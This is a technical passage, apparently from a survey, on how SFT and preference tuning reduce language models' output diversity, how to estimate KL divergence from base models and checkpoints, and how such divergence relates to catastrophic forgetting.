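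### Branching factors

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how many choices a model effectively has at each token. Their *branching factor* is exp(H/N), where H is the entropy of a response and N is its length in tokens. A branching factor of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it chose between two equally likely tokens at every step.

Small changes in the branching factor compound over a whole response, because the effective number of responses of N tokens is the branching factor to the power of N. In one pipeline, from the open-source projects RLHFlow and OpenRLHF, SFT lowered the branching factor on a story-writing task from 4.05 to 2.35. For stories of 100 tokens, that reduces the effective number of responses by a factor of about 4 × 10²³. Most of the lost responses would have differed only in wording or made little sense, so the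 model lost fewer distinct stories than responses.

DPO and PPO then each lowered the branching factor slightly further, to 2.17. Iterative DPO, which repeatedly collects new preferences on the model's latest outputs and updates the reference model, avoided part of this loss. Yang and colleagues suggest that the fresh outputs expose the model to neglected responses. But PPO also trains on the model's latest outputs, and it narrowed the model as much as ordinary DPO did, so fresh outputs can't be the whole explanation. The updated reference or the new preference labels may have made the difference.

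On the same story task, SFT reduced the OLMo-2 7B model's branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13B model, DPO had the larger effect, at 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. With only one training run per size, it is unclear whether size, the details of the recipe or chance caused the difference.

### How much of the loss comes before the checkpoint

Readers can use these measurements to estimate what share of the total diversity loss happens before preference tuning starts. KL divergence from the fine-tuned checkpoint can't capture that earlier loss.

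| Model | Measure | Share of the loss that SFT caused |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Embedding distance, 15 tasks | about 100% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Embedding distance, 15 tasks | 58% |
| OLMo-2 7B | Surprise score, AlpacaEval | 76% |
| OLMo-2 7B | Surprise score, NoveltyBench | 63% |
| OLMo-2 7B | Branching factor, stories | 67–78% |
| OLMo-2 13B | Branching factor, stories | 37–41% |
| RLHFlow and OpenRLHF pipeline | Branching factor, stories | 90% |

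The OLMo-2 values are ranges because the published percentage for DPO could be a share of either the base model's branching factor or the SFT checkpoint's. The two OLMo-2 rows also leave out the final reinforcement learning stage.

In six of the seven rows, SFT caused more than half of the loss. The rows aren't independent, though, because all but one come from models by the Allen Institute for AI and three describe the same model. They are good evidence that the loss from SFT is often large, but weak evidence of its typical size.

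Each stage's share of the lost diversity also depends on whether one measures the loss by subtraction or by ratio. Instruct kept 62% of the base model's diversity through SFT, then 55% of what was left through DPO and reinforcement learning. SFT therefore removed more percentage points (38 against 28), but the later stages removed a larger fraction of the diversity that remained. Subtraction makes later stages look less damaging because earlier stages have left them less to remove. For example, DPO removed only 4 points from Think, but Think had only 38 left before DPO.

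Karouzos and colleagues also argue that DPO had little effect on Think's diversity because the model was already narrow. The chosen and rejected responses would then both be close to what the model usually produces, which would make the gradients small. This is doubtful, because DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, and the similarity between the two responses in a pair doesn't depend on how narrow the model has become. The simpler explanation, that Think had little diversity left to lose, seems enough.

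### Cases where preference tuning removes more

The averages hide large differences between tasks. In the Instruct lineage, DPO removed more diversity than SFT on six of the 15 tasks.

| Task | Lost at SFT (points) | Lost at DPO (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | 20 | 53 |
| XSum summaries | 37 | 44 |
| Predicting what code does | 9 | 63 |
| Algebra | 10 | 42 |
| Geometry | 9 | 42 |
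| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions | 8 | 48 |

SFT caused less than half of the total loss on each of these tasks, and only 11% on TruthfulQA. On WildBench it caused 95%. The average across tasks was 58%, which is a poor estimate for nearly every individual task.

Earlier studies disagree about which training stage reduces diversity, perhaps partly because they used different tasks. Kirk and colleagues' summarization results suggest that PPO is responsible. Karouzos and colleagues cite Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), who found the steepest drop at DPO in story writing, and O'Mahony and colleagues (2024), who attributed the collapse in creative tasks to the reward step. *Narrative Flattening* cites Hamilton and Mimno (2026), who traced the names, settings and professions that recur in model-written stories to preference data rather than pretraining data. For reasoning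 tasks, Karouzos and colleagues cite Dang and colleagues (2025), who attributed the loss to SFT.

Preference tuning can also increase diversity. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Instruct's diversity fell 39 points at SFT, rose 21 at DPO and fell 37 in reinforcement learning. The last two stages changed diversity in opposite directions, like policies A and B in the frog example, and reporting each stage's KL would not have shown which one increased it.

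### Lost diversity and lost errors

A defender of SFT could object that much of the lost diversity had no value. If a base model gives ten different wrong answers to a math problem and the tuned model gives one right answer, the diversity score falls even though the output has improved.

Karouzos and colleagues tested this on six tasks with checkable answers. They calculated the embedding distance twice, once over all 16 responses and once over only the correct ones, for prompts with at least two correct responses. If the distance among correct responses falls nearly as much as the distance among all responses, the model's correct answers have also become less varied. If only the distance among all responses falls, the model has mainly stopped making varied mistakes.

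They attribute 83% of the loss on IFEval to genuine narrowing, compared with 57–64% on the math tasks, 38% on MBPP (short Python programs) and less than 10% on HumanEval (also Python programs). Their scores for the final Think and Instruct models imply higher figures for most tasks, at 91–95% on IFEval, 60–71% on math and 62–65% on MBPP. For HumanEval, Instruct's scores imply about 10%.

So errors account for part of the loss on every task, but for most of it only on HumanEval and, if the lower figure is right, on MBPP. The HumanEval result is also the least reliable. With 16 attempts per problem, the base model wrote a correct program for only 23 of the 164 problems, so its diversity among correct programs is measured on at most 23 problems, presumably easy ones with an obvious solution. The tuned models' scores cover nearly all the problems.

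Sentence embeddings may also measure differences between programs poorly. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of correct MBPP programs instead, the average difference fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for Think and 0.69 for Instruct. On HumanEval, it fell only from 0.59 to 0.53 for Think and stayed at 0.59 for Instruct.

The same scores show whether the early loss of diversity came mostly from removing incorrect responses. The table gives SFT's share of the total diversity loss in the Instruct lineage, first for all responses and then for correct ones only.

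| Task | All responses | Correct responses only |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 91% | 91% |
| GSM8K | 71% | 61% |
| Algebra | 16% | 15% |
| Geometry | 20% | 9% |
| MBPP | 81% | 71% |
| HumanEval | 94% | 44% |

Counting only correct responses lowers SFT's share of the diversity loss somewhat. The drop is large on HumanEval, where correct programs lost hardly any diversity, but the pattern stays the same on the other tasks. For Think, SFT's share among correct responses was at least 88% on every task except HumanEval, where the published scores leave it unclear. Most of the diversity the Think lineage lost at SFT on these tasks therefore did not come just from errors.

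The tuned models' correct answers were less varied, but the models had not lost the ability to solve GSM8K problems. Every model found a correct answer within 16 attempts on 94–97% of them. The base model benefited more from its variety. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised its accuracy from 56% to 80%, but raised Think's by only 0.4 points. Even so, Think's 93% accuracy on a single attempt was higher than the base model's accuracy with voting.

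The loss of diversity is harder to dismiss for stories and contested questions, where no single answer is correct. The final models kept 37% of the base model's diversity on stories and 22% on contested questions. GPT-4.1-mini preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's 97% of the time, so tuning helps people who want one good story but may not help those who want ten different ones. On contested questions, a less diverse model may present only one view of an issue on which people reasonably disagree, though embedding distance doesn't measure which views were lost.

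The correct-answers filter doesn't work for these tasks, so nobody knows how much of the base model's variety on them came from poor stories and replies that missed the question. A comparable test would keep only responses above a quality threshold, judged the same way at every stage, and then measure their diversity.

### What sampling from checkpoints leaves open

None of the three studies that measured successive stages reports a KL divergence from the checkpoint or the base model. Their diversity scores still give a lower bound on it, because Pinsker's inequality implies that an average pairwise distance, scaled from 0 to 1, can change by at most √KL. On XSum, DPO and reinforcement learning lowered Instruct's score from 0.28 to 0.08, so the final model must be at least 0.04 nats from its checkpoint at the sampling temperature. That bound is very low for a loss of 71% of the checkpoint's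 diversity. Think's average did not change, so it gives no lower bound above zero, and its KL from the checkpoint could be tiny or very large.

The comparisons also can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the data. Each stage changes both the method and the examples, and the Think and Instruct lineages differ in their teachers, the format of their answers and the model that SFT started from. Karouzos and colleagues write only that the location of the diversity loss "co-varies" with the data. Finding the cause would require starting from the same base model, running SFT separately on narrow and broad data, and then applying the same preference tuning to both resulting models.

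Measuring the missing divergences would take much less work. The Allen Institute for AI has released the weights for every stage of both Olmo generations, so anyone can compute the probability of a tuned model's responses under its SFT checkpoint and its base model.

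## How to measure divergence from the base model

Anyone who has the weights of the tuned policy π, the fine-tuned checkpoint s and the base model b can estimate both divergences from one set of responses. The calculation is short, but deciding how to prompt the base model is harder because it hasn't learned to answer in a chat format.

### The procedure

1. Choose prompts that represent the intended use, and put them in π's usual chat format.
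2. Sample responses from π at a temperature of 1, without top-p or any other rule that cuts off unlikely tokens.
3. Run each response through π, s and b, and record the log-probability that each model gives to every token of the response. Leave out the tokens of the prompt.
4. Add up each model's log-probabilities over the response, then compute log π − log s, log π − log b and log s − log b.
5. Average each of the three over the responses to a prompt, and then over prompts.

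The first average estimates KL(π || s) and the second KL(π || b). The third estimates the SFT term, which equals the second KL minus the first. Suppose a frog story has a log-probability of −180 under π, −183 under s and −215 under b. It contributes 3 nats to the KL to the checkpoint, 35 to the KL to the base and 32 to the SFT term.

Lambert's *Lecture 10* implements the two-model version in a few lines of code. A developer who already logs KL to the checkpoint only needs to add a pass through the base model. If reinforcement learning starts directly from the base model, as in an OLMo-2 7B run that Lambert shows, the logged KL already measures divergence from the base.

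The sampling settings matter because the log-ratios must be averaged over π's own distribution. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* says its estimate is unbiased only when the scored tokens come from the model under study. If responses are sampled at a temperature of 0.6 but scored at 1, the average log-ratio doesn't estimate the KL of either distribution. To study what users get at 0.6, one has to score π at 0.6 too.

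Truncating the base model's distribution, as top-p sampling does, makes the KL infinite if it gives zero probability to a token that π uses. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a token-level study from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares truncated distributions and therefore uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can't exceed ln 2 (0.69 nats) per token. The per-token values are useful for locating changes, but they don't add up to a divergence between whole responses.

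### What outsiders can and cannot measure

In addition to samples from the finished model, the procedure requires the base model's weights, or at least a service that returns the base model's log-probability for any given text. Developers of closed models don't publish the base weights, so outsiders can't measure these models' KL to the base.

Yang and colleagues point out that most open model releases, including Llama 3, leave out the intermediate checkpoints. For those models, outsiders can measure KL(π || b) but not KL(π || s), which requires the fine-tuned checkpoint.

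All three models must also split text into the same tokens. Models from one family usually do, but chat training often introduces a special end-of-turn token that the base model may never have seen. If the base model gives that token a probability of 1 in 100,000 or less, as it would if it spread probability evenly over a 100,000-token vocabulary, the token alone adds at least 11.5 nats, which could exceed everything else in the measurement. Researchers can either treat the chat model's end-of-turn token and the base model's end-of-text token as the same event, or exclude the ending token and report that they did.

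### How to prompt the base model

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists several unhelpful ways a base model can respond to a bare question: repeating it, inventing more questions, adding background, and answering in a way that people don't like. Avoiding these responses adds to π's KL to the base. The tuned policy should keep its own chat format, but the experimenter can choose what text comes before the response in the base model's context.

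| Text before the response | What the KL to the base includes | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| The bare prompt | The switch from continuing text to answering, plus style and content | Nothing marks where the question ends |
| π's chat template | The same changes, plus the base's reaction to the template | The base may not know the template's markers |
| A plain-text template with headings for question and answer | Less of the switch to answering, plus style and content | The wording of the headings affects the result |
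| Several example questions and answers | Mostly style and content that differ from the examples | The examples pull the base toward their own style |

Using π's chat template gives all three models exactly the same input, but a base model behaves almost arbitrarily after markers it never learned. A large KL from the base model might reflect only that arbitrary behavior.

Examples in the prompt can get a base model to answer well. Lin and colleagues put a system prompt and as few as three examples before each question, a method they call URIAL. With URIAL, the untuned Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or surpassed their tuned versions on 1,000 instructions. This suggests that much of a base model's failure to answer comes from the prompt.

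The drawback of putting examples in the base model's prompt is that they change the reference distribution. URIAL's examples affirm the question, list details and end with a summary that includes safety disclaimers. A policy that always answers this way will have a low KL to a base model prompted with these examples, even if the base model would answer in many different ways without them. Using examples in varied styles reduces this problem, and repeating the measurement with several sets shows how much the result depends on the choice of examples.

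Adding examples c to the base model's prompt reduces the KL by the average over π's responses of log b(y|c, x) − log b(y|x), which is how much the examples raise the log-probability of those responses. Reporting KL with and without examples therefore shows how much of the divergence a prompt can remove.

The prompt format also affects the tuned model. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five instruction-tuned models the same tasks with the full chat template and as bare instructions. Diversity was higher with the bare instructions in 41 of 45 comparisons. On one set of stories, removing the template raised embedding diversity from 0.19 to 0.38 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 0.39 to 0.56 for Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which is itself a fine-tuned checkpoint.

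Replacing the real markers with fake ones increased diversity only a little, and plain "user" and "assistant" labels still gave much less diversity than the bare instruction. Some of the added diversity may be text that doesn't follow the instruction, because tuned models follow instructions less reliably in a format they weren't trained on. Even so, comparing a tuned model in its template with a base model on a bare prompt changes both the weights and the prompt.

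### Separating non-answers from the rest

There is a way to remove the base model's non-answers from the KL without giving it examples. Let A be the set of responses that answer the prompt, and let b_A be the base model restricted to A, with its probabilities rescaled to sum to one. If π always answers, then

KL(π || b) = ln[1/b(A)] + KL(π || b_A).

The first term is the divergence that comes from always answering. It is 4.6 nats if the base model answers one time in 100. The second term compares π with only the base model's answers, so it is more relevant to the question about diversity.

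To estimate b(A), one can sample from the base model and have people or a judge model count the answers. If answers are rare, this takes many samples. With ten answers in 1,000 samples, the standard error of the first term is about 0.3 nats. The second term still includes differences in style, such as headings or a polite opening, and the split between the two terms depends on what the judges accept as an answer.

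### Where in the response the models differ

The KL for a whole response is the sum of the expected KLs at each token, so one can also plot the KL at each position. Lin and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-Chat answer 1,000 questions, always taking its most likely token, and checked how the base model ranked each token in the same context. The base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank". The KL at each token fell as the response went on.

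However, a tuned model can lose diversity and still agree with the base on the most likely token. Suppose the base gives its top token 30% probability and the tuned model gives it 99%, scaling the other tokens down equally so that their combined probability falls from 70% to 1%. Lin and colleagues' method would count this position as unshifted, but the KL there is 1.14 nats.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) similarly found that, in refusals of harmful requests, most of the KL between aligned and unaligned models falls on the first few tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. The earlier tokens in a response largely determine the later ones, so the gradients of SFT and DPO are small at late positions, and training changes the model's predictions there very little.

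Later work shows that this pattern depends on the training method. *Sparse but Critical* scored text from models trained from the base model Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning on math. Divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions with one training method and more than 98% with another. Even with the second method, a response of 5,000 tokens could have nearly 100 tokens where divergence was not near zero. Divergence was highest at the start of a response and rose slightly again at the end.

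SFT on the same base model changed many more positions and raised divergence throughout the response. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) also measured higher KL from the original model after SFT than after reinforcement learning. So the early tokens may account for much less of the KL when the SFT data consists of long reasoning.

Models that deliberate before answering can diverge from the base model throughout a response. The models in *ShallowDefend* (2026) assess the user's intent before committing to a reply, while the base model starts answering immediately. They diverge sharply from the base model at the first token and continue to diverge after it. Much of that KL probably reflects a difference in the order of the response rather than a loss of possible answers.

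The measured divergence also depends on the prompts. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trained a model to reason about safety. The model's KL to the base stayed high throughout the response on safety prompts but was very low on general ones. An average over a mixture of the two would mainly reflect the share of safety prompts.

### The nudging experiment

Yang and colleagues found that at the start of a response, the branching factor (the effective number of choices per token) can fall from about 12 in a base model to 1.2 in an aligned one. They suggest that alignment mostly steers the model toward stylistic openings such as "Sure", and that the base model already has a narrow range of continuations after them.

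In a test of this, the base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of each response. Whenever its most likely token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word. Most of these words came early in the response, and the base model's branching factor then dropped quickly. Since the small model supplied only occasional words, the low entropy afterwards came from the base model.

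The experiment supports their explanation, but part of the drop may occur because models become more predictable as they condition on more of their own text. Another of their experiments shows this effect even when the text is random characters. Replacing the start of a response with random tokens made the branching factor jump and then generally fall again, in both base and aligned models. Giving the base model openings of the same length from its own samples would show how much of the drop is specific to the aligned style.

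The nudging rule also intervenes where the base model is most uncertain. *Nudging* (2024), which introduced the method, found that base and aligned models disagree more often at these positions. Much of the base model's variety also comes from these positions, so changing a few of them can remove a lot of that variety.

### Whether the loss is shallow

These results could mean that preference tuning and SFT leave most of the base model's diversity intact behind a narrow choice of openings. The KL can be split to test this. Let o be the first few tokens of a response and z the rest. Then

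KL(π || b) = KL of the openings + average, over π's openings, of KL(π(z|o) || b(z|o)).

If the second term is near zero, π continues its usual openings almost as the base model would, but the loss for users can still be severe. Suppose the first sentence of a frog story determines which of eight plots follows, and all eight are equally likely under the base model, but π always starts with the same one. Users then never get the other seven plots, even though all the divergence, 2.08 nats, is in the first sentence.

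If the change is shallow, π still continues other first sentences as the base model would, so a user can get the missing plots by supplying those sentences. The second term can't establish that π does this, because it averages over openings that π already uses. A better test is to sample openings from the base model, have both models continue them, and compare the continuations.

The evidence suggests that the loss of diversity depends partly on the prompt. Yun and colleagues recovered some diversity by changing only the prompt, so the tuned weights could still produce it. *Represented but misread* (2026) notes that other studies found much of what fine-tuning adds concentrated at the chat-template and system-prompt tokens. But *Sparse but Critical* found changes throughout the response after SFT, which are hard to explain by those opening tokens alone.

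### The direction of the divergence

As the earlier frog examples showed, KL to the base can stay small after a near-total collapse, while the forward KL, KL(b || π), becomes large.

Suppose the base model gives eight plots equal probability, while the tuned model π gives one of them 99.3% and each of the other seven 0.1%. The reverse KL, KL(π‖base), is 2.02 nats, close to its value of 2.08 nats (ln 8) when π produces only one plot. The forward KL, KL(base‖π), is 3.97 nats and grows without limit as the probabilities of the other seven plots approach zero.

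Forward KL is awkward during training because it requires samples from the reference model and not from the policy (Liu, Liu et al., 2026, *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*). After training, it is easy to estimate by sampling from b, scoring the same tokens under b and π, and averaging log b − log π.

With a bare prompt, most samples from the base model b may be non-answers, which π is supposed to make rare. The forward KL would then be large even if π had kept every useful answer. Restricting the samples to answers fixes this. The average of log b − log π − log b(A) over these samples, where b(A) is the probability that the base model gives an answer, gives KL(b_A || π), where b_A is the base model's distribution restricted to answers. This KL becomes large when π has dropped answers that the base model often gave.

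### Whole responses, tokens and length

KL adds up over tokens, so a longer response has more room for divergence. If tuning doubles the length of answers, the KL per response may rise even if the range of ideas stays the same. Dividing by length creates the opposite problem, because padding an answer makes the policy look closer to the base model. If the policy diverges by 5 nats in the opening and nowhere else, the average is 0.1 nats per token for a 50-token answer and 0.01 for a 500-token answer.

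There are also two ways to average per token. Suppose one response has 100 tokens and a log-ratio of 10, and another has 1,000 tokens and a log-ratio of 20. Dividing the total log-ratio by the total number of tokens gives 0.027 nats, while averaging the two responses' per-token log-ratios (0.1 and 0.02) gives 0.06. The KL per response is 15 nats either way, so it is the better main figure to report, along with the mean response length.

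Limiting response length can also lower the measured KL. If every response is cut off after 200 tokens, the result is the KL of those first 200 tokens, which can't be higher than the KL of full responses. This is acceptable if every model in the comparison has the same limit.

### Three estimators and their errors

Nobody can add up the KL over all possible texts, so every published value is an estimate from samples. For a response drawn from π, let r be the base model's probability for it divided by π's. The three common estimators, which go back to Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, are

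k1 = −log r,  k2 = ½(log r)²,  k3 = r − 1 − log r.

The procedure above uses k1. Its average is exactly the KL, although individual values can be negative. k2 is never negative but is biased. k3 adds r − 1 to k1, and this term averages to zero if π gives some probability to everything the base model can produce. k3 is also never negative, and its values vary less than k1's when the two models are close.

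A narrow policy is far from a broad base model. The policy in the table gives one plot a probability of 99.3% and each of the other seven 0.1%, and its true KL divergence from the base is 2.02 nats.

| Estimator | Value when π gives its usual plot | Value when π gives another plot | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 2.07 | −4.83 | 2.02 | 0.58 |
| k2 | 2.15 | 11.7 | 2.21 | 0.79 |
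| k3 | 1.20 | 119 | 2.02 | 9.8 |

The k3 average is right only because a few rare samples have very large values. About half of all batches of 100 samples contain none of the seven rare plots, and k3 then gives 1.20 nats while k1 gives 2.07, so k3 makes a collapsed policy look closer to the base model than it is. In a batch with just one rare plot, the k3 average is too high, at about 2.4 nats.

Liu and colleagues show the same failure with a narrow bell curve measured against a wide one. The true KL was 1.13. In four runs of 10,000 samples each, the k1 estimates ranged from 1.126 to 1.135 and the k3 estimates from 0.66 to 0.98.

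They also show that k3 is biased when the sampled distribution excludes outcomes that the reference allows. In their example, the true KL is 0.69, but k3 averages 0.19. Top-p sampling from π causes this bias because it removes tokens that the base model can still produce.

The problem also occurs in language models. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, tuned a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews. The tuned model's KL from its starting checkpoint was 6.76 nats. With one sample per prompt, k1 had a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute k3's low average to numerical instability.

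Their own estimator replaces the log-ratio of each sampled token with the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions. This lowered the standard deviation to 0.11, so it needs about half as many samples as k1 for the same precision. It requires each model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, whereas k1 needs them only for the sampled tokens.

Training libraries often compute k3 for each token and sum the results, which keeps the ratios smaller than they would be for whole responses. The problem can still appear at tokens where π is nearly certain and the base model is not, as at the start of many chat responses. Because π is usually closer to s than to b, k3 may be adequate for KL to the checkpoint but much too low for KL to the base. Subtracting the first estimate from the second would then understate the SFT term. With k1, the subtraction is exact for every response.

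The best estimator for reporting KL may differ from the one used in the training loss. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show that k1 and k3 both estimate the KL without bias in their setting, but using either as a loss gives a biased gradient. With k1 as the loss, the average gradient is zero, so the penalty has no systematic effect.

### What to report

Two papers' values for KL to the base are comparable only if their base models and measurement choices match. A useful report would state:

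- the exact base model, checkpoint and tuned policy, including which round of SFT produced the checkpoint;
- the prompts, the chat format for π and s, and the full text that the base model read before each response;
- the sampling temperature, any truncation, the length limit and the treatment of the end-of-turn token;
- KL to the checkpoint, KL to the base and their difference, in nats per response, with the mean response length;
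- the estimator, the number of prompts and responses, and standard errors that account for differences between prompts;
- the share of the base model's samples that answer the prompt, and the forward KL from those answers;
- a diversity score for all three models on the same prompts, with the same sampling settings.

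## What measured divergence from the base model predicts

Several studies measure how far a model has diverged from its starting model, then compare that divergence with another change in the model. This is usually catastrophic forgetting, the loss of skills the model had before the new training. Most of these studies call the starting model the "base", even though it has usually already been instruction-tuned. In this section, "starting model" means the model before the new training, whether or not it was instruction-tuned, and "base model" still means a model that has only been pretrained.

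### Forgetting in RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on three new tasks: solving math problems, answering chemistry questions and using software tools. For each task they trained dozens of models with SFT or GRPO, varying settings such as the learning rate. GRPO's reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, and they used no KL penalty. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, factual knowledge and coding.

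GRPO improved on the new tasks while its scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed. SFT could reach similar accuracy on the new tasks, but only by losing old skills, most sharply in math.

To explain the gap, Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measurement that predicts forgetting whatever the training method. The best predictor was the forward KL from the starting model to the trained model, averaged over prompts from the new task. For the language models, a quadratic curve predicting forgetting from this KL had an R² of 0.71. Computing the KL requires no data from the old tasks, which helps because nobody can list everything a language model could do before fine-tuning.

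At equal accuracy on the new task, SFT moved further from the starting model than GRPO did. The paper's title refers to reinforcement learning's tendency to find a solution close to the starting model.

### A test with handwritten digits

Training language models to convergence hundreds of times takes too much compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues also built a small test called ParityMNIST. The network takes an image of a handwritten digit and has to output any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 6, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. They pretrained the network on 500 of these images and 500 pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only on the digits and measured how much it forgot about clothing. With about 500 runs and checkpoints per method, they could compare many possible predictors of forgetting.

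| Change from the starting network | R² with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Weights, three measures | 0.34–0.58 |
| Internal activations, two measures | 0.52–0.55 |

Reverse KL predicted nearly as well as forward KL, and both were clearly better predictors than the change in weights. The paper's claim that no alternative approached the predictive power of forward KL is therefore too strong for reverse KL.

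Shenfeld and colleagues also used the digits to test what causes forgetting. In one SFT run, every even digit had the label 0 and every odd digit the label 1. In another, even digits had the label 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5. The two runs had different trade-offs between accuracy and forgetting, but their forgetting followed the same curve when plotted against KL. Shenfeld and colleagues then computed the always-correct label distribution with the lowest KL from the starting network, which is the network's own distribution with the wrong labels removed and the rest scaled up. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so SFT doesn't have to cause more forgetting.

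### Why SFT moves further

The main reason seems to be where the training examples come from. On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues compared two methods that learn from the model's current outputs with two that learn from fixed responses. One method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. The methods that used current outputs moved less from the starting model for the same accuracy, whether or not they used wrong answers.

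The preference-tuning method SimPO, which used fixed responses, produced results similar to those of SFT. If DPO behaves similarly, this would fit the Olmo 3 Instruct lineage, which lost much more diversity during DPO than during reinforcement learning.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, with a right-or-wrong reward, policy-gradient training converges to the always-correct policy with the lowest reverse KL from the starting policy. The proof depends on conditions that neural networks don't generally meet, and the collapses in GX-Chen and colleagues' two-answer task show that real training can end at a different policy.

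In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) treat SFT as minimizing forward KL and reinforcement learning as minimizing reverse KL, and compare the two using one bell curve for old skills and another for the new task. When the model was a single bell curve, forward KL kept slightly more of the old skills. When the model had a separate curve for each, forward KL lost 12% of the overlap with the old curve, while reverse KL left it largely intact. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such comparisons. In a similar analysis by other researchers, the objectives differed in more than the direction of the KL, because the forward-KL objective fitted only new data while the reverse-KL objective fitted a mixture that included the old behavior.

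### Where the prediction weakens

Chen and colleagues also tested the link between KL and forgetting in language models. They trained instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models on one of three tasks: following checkable instructions (IFEval), answering factual questions (MMLU) or reaching a target number by arithmetic (Countdown). The table gives their results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. "Lost" is the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points.

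| Training | IFEval: KL | Lost | MMLU: KL | Lost | Countdown: KL | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a larger model's answers | 61.1 | 26.2 | 48.4 | 28.9 | 1,254.7 | 24.2 |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | 52.4 | 6.9 | 39.3 | 34.6 | 796.7 | 25.3 |
| GRPO | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 70.6 | −0.6 |

For this model and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct together, the correlation between forward KL and forgetting was 0.52 (R² = 0.27). GRPO had the lowest KL and the least forgetting in every case. But between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger KL had more forgetting in only two of six cases.

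Raw KL values also can't be compared between tasks. GRPO on Countdown reached a KL of 70.6 without forgetting anything, while the Qwen model lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0 after SFT on its own MMLU answers.

Chen and colleagues drew five responses per prompt from the starting model and ran SFT on the correct ones. For each prompt, these are samples from the starting model's distribution with the wrong answers removed, the same kind of target that worked so well on ParityMNIST. Yet after this training for MMLU, the Llama model lost 34.6 points, and its KL was nearly ten times GRPO's. A target close to the starting model therefore doesn't prevent forgetting if training overshoots it. The small number of examples per prompt and the high learning rate may both have contributed. A lower learning rate reduced both the forgetting and the gain on the new task. Generating new responses at the start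 of each pass through the data avoided most of the forgetting.

### Evidence from KL penalties

Chen and colleagues found that GRPO had a similar trade-off between learning and forgetting with and without a KL penalty, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. This result doesn't rule out that large divergence causes forgetting, because GRPO produces little divergence even without a penalty.

A KL penalty can make more difference in SFT. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that a penalty with a coefficient of only 0.001 substantially reduced forgetting, and the model learned the new task slightly better than with ordinary fine-tuning. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found less consistent benefits when instruction-tuned models learned from new documents.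 When four models were trained on the same invented news stories, a penalty prevented most of the losses in instruction following, math and code for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, but not for the other three.

The same paper compared KL with forgetting across six fine-tuning runs for each combination of model and documents. After training on the news stories, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.54. After training on biomedical documents, three of the four were negative, between −0.40 and −0.55. With six runs, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in size to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so these results neither confirm nor refute the link.

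### A larger divergence with less forgetting

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found a case where the model that diverged more forgot less. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, then continued with reinforcement learning. The final model had a larger forward KL from the starting model than the SFT checkpoint did, but kept more of the starting model's skills.

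They suggest that preserving the model's internal circuits matters more than keeping its outputs close to the starting model's. A circuit here is a set of attention heads that together produce a behavior. Attention heads are the parts of the network that move information between tokens. The starting model's circuit for the science questions had 297 heads. The SFT checkpoint's circuit shared 52% of them, while the circuit after reinforcement learning shared 68%.

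Rojas Nunez and colleagues studied the pipeline that preference tuning uses, with reinforcement learning after SFT, and found that the checkpoint closer to the starting model had forgotten more. They measured KL on prompts from the old tasks instead of the new one, so their result does not directly test Shenfeld and colleagues' prediction. They also studied only one model.

### What "base" means in these studies

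Of the experiments compared so far that have a measured outcome, only two would count as starting from a base model in the strict sense. One is ParityMNIST, which isn't a language task. The other is in *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which compared SFT, GRPO and its own method, GFT. GFT learns from a mixture of demonstrations, a teacher model's answers and the model's own samples. SFT moved furthest from the pretrained starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, while GRPO and GFT stayed close to it.

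Gan and colleagues interpret this as explaining forgetting, but they did not measure KL and forgetting on the same model. They measured forgetting on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which lost 7.6 points on a set of simple math word problems after SFT, lost 1.7 after GFT and gained 1.8 after GRPO. This order agrees with the KL results.

| Study | Starting model | Where KL was measured | Relation to forgetting |
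|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues, language models | Instruction-tuned | New task | R² = 0.71 |
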